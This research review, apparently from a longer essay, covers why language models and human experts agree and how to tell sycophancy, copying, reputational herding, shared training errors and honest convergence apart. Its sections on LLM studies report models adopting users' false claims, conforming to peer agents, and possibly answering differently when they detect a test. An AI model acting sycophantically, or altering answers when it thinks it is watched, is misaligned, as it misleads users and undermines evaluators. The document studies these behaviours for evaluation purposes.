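A language model that has learned from experts' publications depends on many people. Barnett describes a human case with the same structure, in which Dawn asks three friends who work independently and adopts the majority answer. If each friend is right 80% of the time, Dawn is right 90% of the time, so she is more accurate than any of them. But her answer gives no new evidence to someone who has already heard all three friends.

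A listener who has heard only one friend does learn something from Dawn, because her answer carries information about the other two. If she agrees with that friend, the listener's confidence in the answer should rise from 80% to 91%. A listener who mistook her for an independent adviser with 90% accuracy would raise it to 97%.

A model that repeats the most common expert view is in Dawn's position. It may be more accurate than any single expert but still add little for someone who has already consulted several. If all the experts relied on a flawed trial, the model will repeat their error. A model that can redo a calculation or detect a conflict between two papers is more like Chad when he catches some of Beth's mistakes, so its agreement is stronger evidence.

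Random variation in a model's answers does not have the same benefit. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he contradicts her. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not, but someone who already knows Beth's answer learns only whether he rolled a six.

### Condorcet's theorem when jurors share evidence

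Condorcet's theorem implies that a large enough jury of competent, independent voters is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List considered jurors who all see the same evidence. In their model, each juror has the same probability, greater than one half, of interpreting the evidence as an ideal observer would, and the jurors' judgments are independent given the evidence. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority matches the ideal interpretation approaches one. The probability that the majority is right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

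Let m be the probability that the evidence points to the truth, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and let L = p/(1−p). After n jurors have unanimously voted "guilty",

odds of guilt = prior odds × [mLⁿ + (1−m)] / [(1−m)Lⁿ + m]

Suppose that m is 0.9, p is 0.7 and the prior odds are even. Each juror is then right 66% of the time. The table compares these jurors with equally accurate ones who each have separate evidence:

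| Unanimous jurors | Belief in guilt, separate evidence | Belief in guilt, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 96% | 89% |
| 12 | 99.97% | 90% |

If a conviction requires 95% confidence, no jury can justify one on this evidence. Dietrich and List point out that in such a case even a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough.

Secret voting prevents voters from influencing one another, but it does not guarantee that their votes are independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, voters may still share evidence, concepts, methods or a hot and noisy room. One could treat voters as independent once all these shared circumstances are held fixed. But in some circumstances, the misleading ones, voters will be wrong more often than right, and Condorcet's theorem does not allow for that.

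A revised theorem allows for them, provided that favourable circumstances are at least as common as equally misleading ones. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability cannot exceed the probability of favourable circumstances plus half the probability of neutral ones. Suppose that voters are right 60% of the time in favourable circumstances, which occur in 70% of cases, and 40% of the time in the rest. A single voter is then right in 54% of all cases, the majority of 101 voters in 69%, and the majority of an even larger group in no more than 70%.

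### Two questions and no shared flaw

A question's difficulty is also a circumstance that advisers share. Barnett mentions a class whose teacher explains some topics well and others badly, so that students who never copy still tend to get the same problems wrong. The effect can be large even with two models and two yes-or-no questions. Suppose that each model has a 90% chance of answering the easy question correctly and a 30% chance of answering the hard one correctly, and that on each question their errors are independent:

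| | Easy question | Hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model is right | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Both are right | 81% | 9% | 45% |
| Both are wrong | 1% | 49% | 25% |
| They agree | 82% | 58% | 70% |

A researcher who knew only that each model is right 60% of the time would expect them to agree in 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of cases. They actually agree in 70%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.375 across the two questions. This correlation disappears when each question is considered separately, so it does not indicate a shared flaw.

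A listener who can't tell which question is hard should not treat the two models' answers as independent. When the models agree, they are right 64% of the time (45/70), whereas a listener who assumed independence would expect 69%. If the listener knew that the question was the hard one, agreement would be a reason to doubt the answer, since the models are right only 16% of the time when they agree on that question.

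### Null models and question difficulty

The expected figure of 52% comes from a null model, a statistical account of how often advisers would agree if they were independent. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that nobody can measure excess agreement without choosing such a model, and that the choice can determine the result. All three had done earlier research that raised concerns about monoculture: Jo on pricing algorithms, Garg on correlated errors in language models, and Raghavan on pricing algorithms and the hiring model.

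They reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with 72 language models on Helm and 451 on Hugging Face. Their null model comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations:

P(model j is right on question i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is larger for easier questions, and aᵢ measures how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. In the two-question example, with both abilities set to zero, a d of 1.28 gives 90% and a d of −0.52 gives 30%. Jo and colleagues estimated these quantities from the data and subtracted each predicted probability from the actual outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. They then measured how strongly these differences correlated between models. For the main analysis, they treated each answer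 option as a separate item, which retains some information about the mistakes a model made.

Jo and colleagues compared this null model with three that ignore difficulty: their own formula with every d set to zero, Kim and colleagues' baseline, and a similar measure by Shashwat Goel and others. All three indicated substantial excess agreement. When they allowed difficulty to vary, the correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The pattern was much the same when they treated each question as a single item.

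Models on these leaderboards do fail together as often as Kim and colleagues reported, and a listener who consults several of them should expect it. It is unclear whether this happens because developers built the models alike or because some questions are hard for any model. The effect of adjusting for difficulty also varies with the data, since Hossain and colleagues found that it hardly changed the correlation between leading models.

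### Which models the researcher includes

Researchers infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a mistake that every model shares looks the same as a hard question. Suppose ten models have all learned the same myth about a historical date. In a null model fitted to those ten, the question will look very hard and their agreement will not look unusual. If the researcher adds ten models that answer correctly, the question will look less hard, and the first ten models' shared error will stand out.

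Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 57 simple prediction programs that judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the others used different methods. When the researchers analysed the forests alone, they appeared uncorrelated despite their similar design. Correlations among the forests emerged as the researchers added the other programs, and then 25 artificial ones whose answers were right or wrong at random. Similarly, OpenAI's models on Helm appeared unrelated when analysed alone, but correlated when models from other companies were included. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the models available for comparison are alike.

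Jo and colleagues also prove that variety among the models and questions makes the estimates more stable. Many sets of abilities and difficulties may fit the data almost equally well, but the distance between them is at most proportional to 1/√h, where h measures how much the models and questions vary in the direction where they vary least.

### A null model that explains any agreement

A null model can also be too flexible. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers among m language models, there is a null model that treats the language models as independent and still reproduces the pattern exactly. This null model needs at most 2ᵐ hidden types of question.

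The proof uses a null model with eight types of question, one for each pattern of right and wrong answers that three language models can produce. On a question of the type "right, wrong, wrong", the first language model is certain to be right and the other two are certain to be wrong. Because these outcomes are certain, learning one does not change the probability of another, so they are independent. The researcher then sets each type's frequency to that of its pattern in the data.

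Such a null model would fit even an AI model that copied every answer from another, using only two types of question, those that both get right and those that both get wrong. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that advisers are independent. Less extreme null models have the same tendency. When Jo and colleagues increased the number of separate abilities in their formula from 1 to 64, the unexplained correlations fell towards zero on both leaderboards.

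They conclude that researchers should choose a null model on theoretical grounds, by deciding in advance which sources of agreement count as expected. Overall ability and question difficulty are obvious candidates, but shared training may be what the researchers are investigating. Researchers should also use varied models and questions, and justify their choice of both. They should then compare results under several reasonable null models and, if the results differ, look for the reason.

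Jo and colleagues followed this advice by fitting a null model with two kinds of ability. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that seemed to follow developer and model family. The clusters did not correspond to overall accuracy or to strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models show some monoculture. On Helm, almost all the variation lay along a single dimension of ability. The models may share nothing beyond the difficulty of the questions, or they may all be too similar for the data to reveal what they share. Jo and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right, or which null model would suit free-text answers, the form in which most people receive advice from chatbots.

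### Agreement when independence is unknown

A listener usually has only a few answers and no leaderboard. Kelly suggests treating agreement as something to explain. Agreement supports an answer only if the best explanation for it includes the answer being true. A plausible rival explanation weakens that support even without evidence for the rival, and Bayes' rule shows by how much.

Suppose a yes-or-no question has an even prior and each adviser is right 70% of the time. The advisers may be independent, or they may all be repeating one source that is right 70% of the time. The last column gives the warranted belief in the majority's answer for a listener who initially thinks these two possibilities equally likely:

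| What the listener hears | Certainly independent | Certainly one source | Either, equally likely at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four advisers agree | 97% | 70% | 75% |
| Ten advisers agree | 99.98% | 70% | 71% |
| Three agree and one disagrees | 84% | – | 84% |

The listener's belief of 75% is much closer to 70% than to 97% because unanimity suggests a single source. Four independent advisers of this quality would all agree only 25% of the time, so hearing four advisers agree raises the probability of a single source from 50% to 80%. If ten advisers agree, a single source is even more likely, and the listener should be slightly less confident than with four. A split of three to one is more convincing than either unanimous panel, because in this example disagreement rules out a single source.

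Real advisers are often partly dependent, so a dissenting voice does not prove that the rest are independent. The figure of 70% also assumes that the source is informative. If the advisers may all be repeating what the listener already believed, their agreement may justify almost no change. Agreement can also be stronger evidence than it would be from independent advisers. Barnett imagines two contrarians who are each right five times out of six but disagree as often as that accuracy allows, so at least one is always right. When they agree, they must both be right. A milder and more realistic case is two people with complementary skills, who almost never make mistakes in the same area.

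When advisers agree, the listener has to estimate how likely they would be to give the same answer if it were wrong. That probability is high for several chatbots asked about a myth that many websites repeat, and usually low for two laboratories that have measured the same quantity with different instruments.

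## How to tell the causes apart

Advisers may all give the same wrong answer because they influence one another, or because they share training, evidence or an audience. A listener who sees only their answers often can't tell which.

### The reflection problem

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, examined this difficulty for social groups in general. When members of a group behave alike, the group's average behaviour may be influencing each member, or the members may share the same circumstances. Manski called the difficulty of telling these apart the reflection problem. Similarly, when a person and a mirror image move together, an observer cannot tell from the movements alone which causes which.

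Suppose three advisers estimate the cost of a project, and their own evidence points to €80,000, €100,000 and €120,000. If each adviser sees the group's average answer and gives it the same weight as their own evidence, their answers settle at €90,000, €100,000 and €110,000. Now suppose nobody sees anyone else's answer, but all three have read a file containing the average of the group's evidence, and each gives the file the same weight as their own evidence. Their answers are the same as in the first case.

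More data of the same kind would not help. Let xᵢ be an adviser's own evidence, yᵢ the adviser's answer, and x̄ and ȳ the group averages. A simple model that allows for both explanations is

yᵢ = βȳ + γx̄ + δxᵢ

where β is the influence of other advisers' answers and γ is the effect of shared evidence. Averaging over the group gives

ȳ = [(γ + δ) / (1 − β)] × x̄

The average answer is always the same multiple of the average evidence, so the data cannot show how much each contributes. In the example, β = ½ and γ = 0 give the same answers as β = 0 and γ = ½.

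A researcher can tell the causes apart by hiding the group's answers. Advisers who were influencing one another go back to €80,000, €100,000 and €120,000, while those who read the file do not change their answers. Hashemi and colleagues used this idea in an experiment with song recommendations. All the worlds for a given model had the same songs, so shared circumstances could not explain why one world favoured different songs from another. When agents saw no recommendation counts, two random halves of a population gave each song nearly the same share. The differences between worlds were larger for all 13 models when agents saw the counts.

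### What each change should do

The table extends this approach to all five causes. Its first four columns show what should happen when a researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. The last column covers the errors that advisers share.

| Cause | Change the user's stated view | Hide the other advisers' answers | Change the judge or the check | Ask in private | Compare errors on equally hard questions |
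|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational herding | Answer moves only if the user is the judge | Herding on other advisers stops; herding on the prior continues | Answer moves towards the adviser's own evidence | Answer moves towards the adviser's own evidence | Extra shared errors where the expected answer is wrong |
| Sycophancy | Answer follows the user | No change | Falls if the adviser seeks approval, not if it is a habit | Falls if the adviser seeks approval, not if it is a habit | Extra shared errors where the same user misleads everyone |
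| Copying | Little change | Copying stops | No change, unless the adviser copies to please the judge | No change, unless the adviser copies to please an audience | Extra shared errors only after advisers see answers |
| Monoculture | No change | No change | No change | No change | Extra shared errors even when advisers answer alone |
| Honest convergence | Answer moves as far as the user's evidence warrants | Small change | No change | No change | No extra shared errors, unless common evidence misleads |

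A researcher can test the effect of the user's view by asking the same question with the user favouring one answer, favouring another or giving no opinion. A sycophantic answer follows the user's view. *BASIL* (2025) points out that an honest answer may also change, since the user's view may be valid evidence. Errors from shared training stay the same because the models had them before the user spoke. Answers copied from other advisers should also change little, unless the adviser treats the user as another adviser. An adviser who herds to impress somebody else has no reason to follow the user. But if the user is the judge, the user's opinion shows which answer will look competent, and this test cannot distinguish herding from sycophancy.

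Hiding the other advisers' answers makes copying impossible. It does not affect sycophancy, because the adviser still knows what the user thinks, and it does not affect monoculture, because that needs no contact between models. Honest advisers can no longer learn from one another, so their answers may become slightly more varied and less accurate. Advisers can no longer protect their reputations by matching a predecessor, but they can still herd on the prior, meaning they can favor the answer that seemed most likely beforehand.

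Telling advisers that the judge will learn the truth does not always stop reputational herding. In the game of coloured balls, evaluators always saw the core, yet advisers who saw an orange shell still did better by saying "blue" when the prior strongly favoured blue. Those advisers also thought blue more likely, so even a private answer of "blue" would not reveal what they had seen. The researcher should instead ask for a probability and score it by its squared distance from the outcome, so that advisers get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. An adviser who saw orange would then report a lower chance of blue than one who saw blue.

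Better scoring should not change the answers of advisers who already report their best estimate, which include honest advisers, models with shared training errors and advisers who copy because they trust the others. It should reduce copying meant to please the judge. It should also reduce sycophancy if the model chooses answers by predicting what will earn approval, but not if it agrees out of habit. In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, even the way users choose which answers to check can turn exaggeration into sycophancy.

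When a researcher asks in private, the adviser has the same information but expects no judge, user or other adviser to see the answer. This removes the reason for reputational herding, and for any sycophancy or copying meant to please an audience. Advisers whom others have persuaded will give the same answer in private as in public, as will honest advisers and models with shared training errors, so private answers may still not be independent.

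These four tests separate monoculture from honest convergence poorly, because neither cause depends much on who is watching or what others say. The test in the last column requires questions with known answers and a null model that allows for difficulty. Models with a monoculture share more errors than difficulty predicts, even when each answers alone. Honest advisers do not, unless their common evidence happens to mislead them. Sycophancy produces extra shared errors when the same mistaken user consults all the advisers, copying when they see the same wrong answers, and herding on the prior when the expected answer is wrong. For numerical forecasts, the overshoot test can also show whether advisers lean towards the consensus or away from it.

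### An invented case

Suppose that four language models and three human experts answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about drug interactions. All the numbers in this example are invented. At first, everything favours the wrong answer: the user states it, the advisers see that three others have given it, and a panel that expects it, and will never learn the truth, rates the advisers' competence. The researchers then change one condition at a time, and finally remove all the pressures together. The table shows the average number of wrong answers per adviser:

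| Condition | Models A and B | Models C and D | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pressures present | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| The user states no view | 22 | 44 | 39 |
| Other advisers' answers hidden | 49 | 21 | 38 |
| Scoring against the truth replaces the panel | 50 | 45 | 22 |
| Private answer, same information | 49 | 46 | 21 |
| All pressures removed | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Models A and B improve when the user states no view, which suggests sycophancy. Their private answers are no better than their public ones, so they seem to agree out of habit. Models C and D improve when they can't see the others' answers, which suggests copying. They repeat the wrong answers in private, so they may have been persuaded or may follow whatever the prompt contains. The experts improve when there is no panel and when they answer in private, even though they still know what the user and the other advisers think,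 as we would expect from reputational herding. Differences of one or two answers could easily be due to chance.

With all the pressures removed, every adviser still gets 20 questions wrong. The researchers now check whether these are the same questions. Suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard, judging by the results of a separate and varied group of advisers. Each of the seven advisers gets 5 of the 50 easy questions wrong and 15 of the 50 hard ones. If their errors are independent at each level of difficulty, the number that two advisers both get wrong should be about

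50 × 0.1² + 50 × 0.3² = 5

On average, two experts share 5 errors, as do a model and an expert, but two models share 15, which suggests monoculture among the models. When the experts have no panel to impress, their agreement looks like honest convergence.

These shared errors determine how reliable the agreement is. Two experts are both right on 65 questions and both wrong on 5, so when they agree they are right 93% of the time. Two models are both right on 75 and both wrong on 15, so they agree more often but are right only 83% of the time when they do, barely better than one model alone. Agreement between a model and an expert is as reliable as agreement between two experts.

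### How the tests can mislead

Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that act together. Suppose the user and the other advisers both favour a wrong answer, and either influence is enough to make the model give it. Removing only one influence would leave the error in place, so each test would wrongly suggest that the influence it removed had no effect. Testing every combination would solve this problem. Four changes that are either on or off give 16 combinations, so each model would have to give 1,600 answers to cover 100 questions. Human experts would remember their earlier answers, so researchers would have to randomly assign different questions or experts to each combination.

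A test can also accidentally change two things at once. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found this problem in SycEval, the test of how often models give in to factual objections. SycEval compares objections made before and after a model answers, to measure the effect of timing. But its simplest early objection names an alternative answer and its simplest late one does not, so the comparison mixes the effect of timing with the effect of naming an alternative.

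Changing the prompt cannot remove what a model learned in training. If raters rewarded familiar answers, a model may keep giving them even when the prompt says that nobody will judge it. If its answer stays the same under such a prompt, that is evidence that the model is not adjusting the answer to look good at that moment, but approval during training may still have shaped how it answers. In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, the company also fixes the reporting rule in training, so telling a finished model that a user checks every answer would not test the theory. Researchers would have to train copies of the same model with different judges or different patterns of checking.

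A model may also detect that it is being tested. A prompt can promise privacy, but the researcher will still read the answer, and a model that infers this may answer as it would in public. Tests may be too short to resemble ordinary use. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) suggests that tests without an earlier conversation may underestimate sycophancy.

### Changing the source and the audience

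*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) varied who made a false claim and who would see the model's answer. The study used questions that Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, could answer correctly, then added a claim that a plausible wrong option was right. The models followed this claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but apparently credible outside sources influenced them much more than the user did. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's answer.

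The researchers next told the models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's claim had about the same effect in both cases. Separate checks showed that the models could distinguish the two cases and use the difference when a task required it. These results count against the idea that the models agreed to win the user's approval. But both prompts said that the score depended only on factual correctness, so pleasing the user would not have raised it in either case.

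The study also shows why a low sycophancy score can be misleading. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggested answer when half the suggestions were correct. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and a reliable source's 98% of the time, compared with 21% and 27% for Opus 5. Opus 5 looks much better on deference to users alone, but it also resisted most suggestions from reliable sources.

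Sycophancy and deference to reliable sources seem to share some internal mechanisms. In two small open models, researchers identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic but also accepted fewer correct suggestions from experts and tools. When the researchers selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two sets of mechanisms overlap only partly.

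Bito and colleagues' experiment with votes on fruit also compared social pressure with information. Besides changing the ballot and the performance review, they told each model that its colleagues either had or had not inspected the room where the fruit would go. Five of the six models conformed more when their colleagues were informed. Four conformed more when they expected to keep working with the same colleagues. One of the exceptions, Llama 3.1 70B, already conformed every time on a named ballot, so it could not conform more.

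Bito and colleagues then examined that model's internal activity. A public ballot and informed colleagues changed this activity in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers. This suggests that social pressure and information may work differently even when they produce the same vote, although the evidence comes from one model and one task.

### Changing what advisers see

*Phantom Consensus* covers 480 decisions, such as whether to approve a case, block it or send it for review. Agents first decided alone, then saw comments that hinted at a wrong decision without stating a vote. In other conditions they saw neutral comments, explicit recommendations or the other agents' original private decisions. The table shows how often three of the nine models were right:

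| | Alone | Neutral comments | Vague hints | Explicit recommendations | Private decisions revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 75.2% | 61.2% | 65.5% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 79.8% | 62.2% | 70.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 74.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% | 78.7% |

Neutral comments had little effect, so the presence of other people's text does not explain the errors. Vague hints did at least as much harm as explicit recommendations, perhaps because the agents misread them. In 77% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash misjudged what most of the others had privately decided. But the study did not collect private answers after the hints, so it cannot show whether the agents had changed their minds or were only going along with the group.

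Huang and colleagues asked for private answers during discussions, and found that false claims changed these more than they changed public statements. Mansuri and colleagues controlled how often agents hid their disagreement. Forcing agents always to state the majority's answer removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Forcing them never to hide disagreement helped only GPT-4o mini, the one model of the four whose public and private answers had differed. Asking the other three for more openness could not recover opinions they no longer held in private.

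Some copying is reasonable, so a researcher also needs to measure how much is too much. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* told nine models how accurate each piece of evidence was and estimated the weight they gave it, where a Bayesian would give every source a weight of 1. In the legal task, where each source was right 55% of the time, the models gave their own evidence a weight of 0.81 and other advisers' decisions more than 1.55. If the weights multiply log-odds, as is usual, a weight of 1.55 means treating an adviser who is right 55% of the time as if they were right about 58% of the time. The models relied too much on other advisers, but the error for each adviser was modest.

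### Changing the judge, and shared errors

If researchers use language models to score the answers, a change in scores may come from the judge instead of the adviser. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, asked four open models to answer questions, read six named people's views and answer again. Six AI judges then rated the same final answers with and without seeing those views. Seeing the views changed the ratings, which made the apparent effect of peer influence larger with some judges and smaller with others.

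The judges also had trouble recognising correct answers without the answer key, giving high ratings to only 73.3% of them, compared with 97.5% when they had the key. Researchers who change what advisers see should therefore hide that change from the judge and, where possible, score answers against the truth.

Comparing shared errors can also mislead, as *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) shows. When six open models worked alone, their majority wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless items as unsafe, but independent errors would have produced a rate of only 8.6%. Hu and Qu attribute the gap to items that were hard for all the models. After a message in which six simulated peers called the items unsafe, the majority flagged every harmless item. But the message had raised the individual error rates so much that independent errors would also have produced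 a rate of 100%. A researcher who checked only whether shared errors exceeded the rate expected from independent errors would have missed the message's influence.

### Combinations that remain untested

The best evidence for language models comes from changing the user's view to detect sycophancy and hiding other advisers' answers to detect copying. Shapira and colleagues also tested sycophancy in private, but none of these studies changed what the user rewards or how the user checks answers. They also didn't test whether sycophancy stays the same when a model can no longer see other advisers' answers.

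The evidence on reputational herding has the largest gaps. None of these studies gave models a factual question and varied only what the judge would know. They also did not test whether models still herd on the prior when other answers are hidden, whether a herding model ignores a user who is not its judge, or whether herding produces extra shared errors on equally hard questions.

There is direct evidence that models' errors overlap when they answer alone, as monoculture predicts. However, Jo and colleagues showed that the amount of overlap left after allowing for question difficulty depends on the statistical null model and on which AI models the researcher includes. Only indirect evidence supports the predictions that these shared errors persist in private and under a different judge. To test those predictions, researchers would have to measure the same models' shared errors while varying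 the audience and the scoring. To identify honest convergence, they would also have to know how good each adviser's evidence was, which is easiest in an experiment that supplies the evidence.

None of these studies tested human experts and language models under the same set of changes. The ball game varied the prior and the evaluator for people, and most of the newer experiments varied the prompt for models. To find out why a chatbot and a doctor agree, researchers would need to give both the same cases and evidence, then vary the patient's stated opinion, whether each sees the other's answer, and how an evaluator will judge them.
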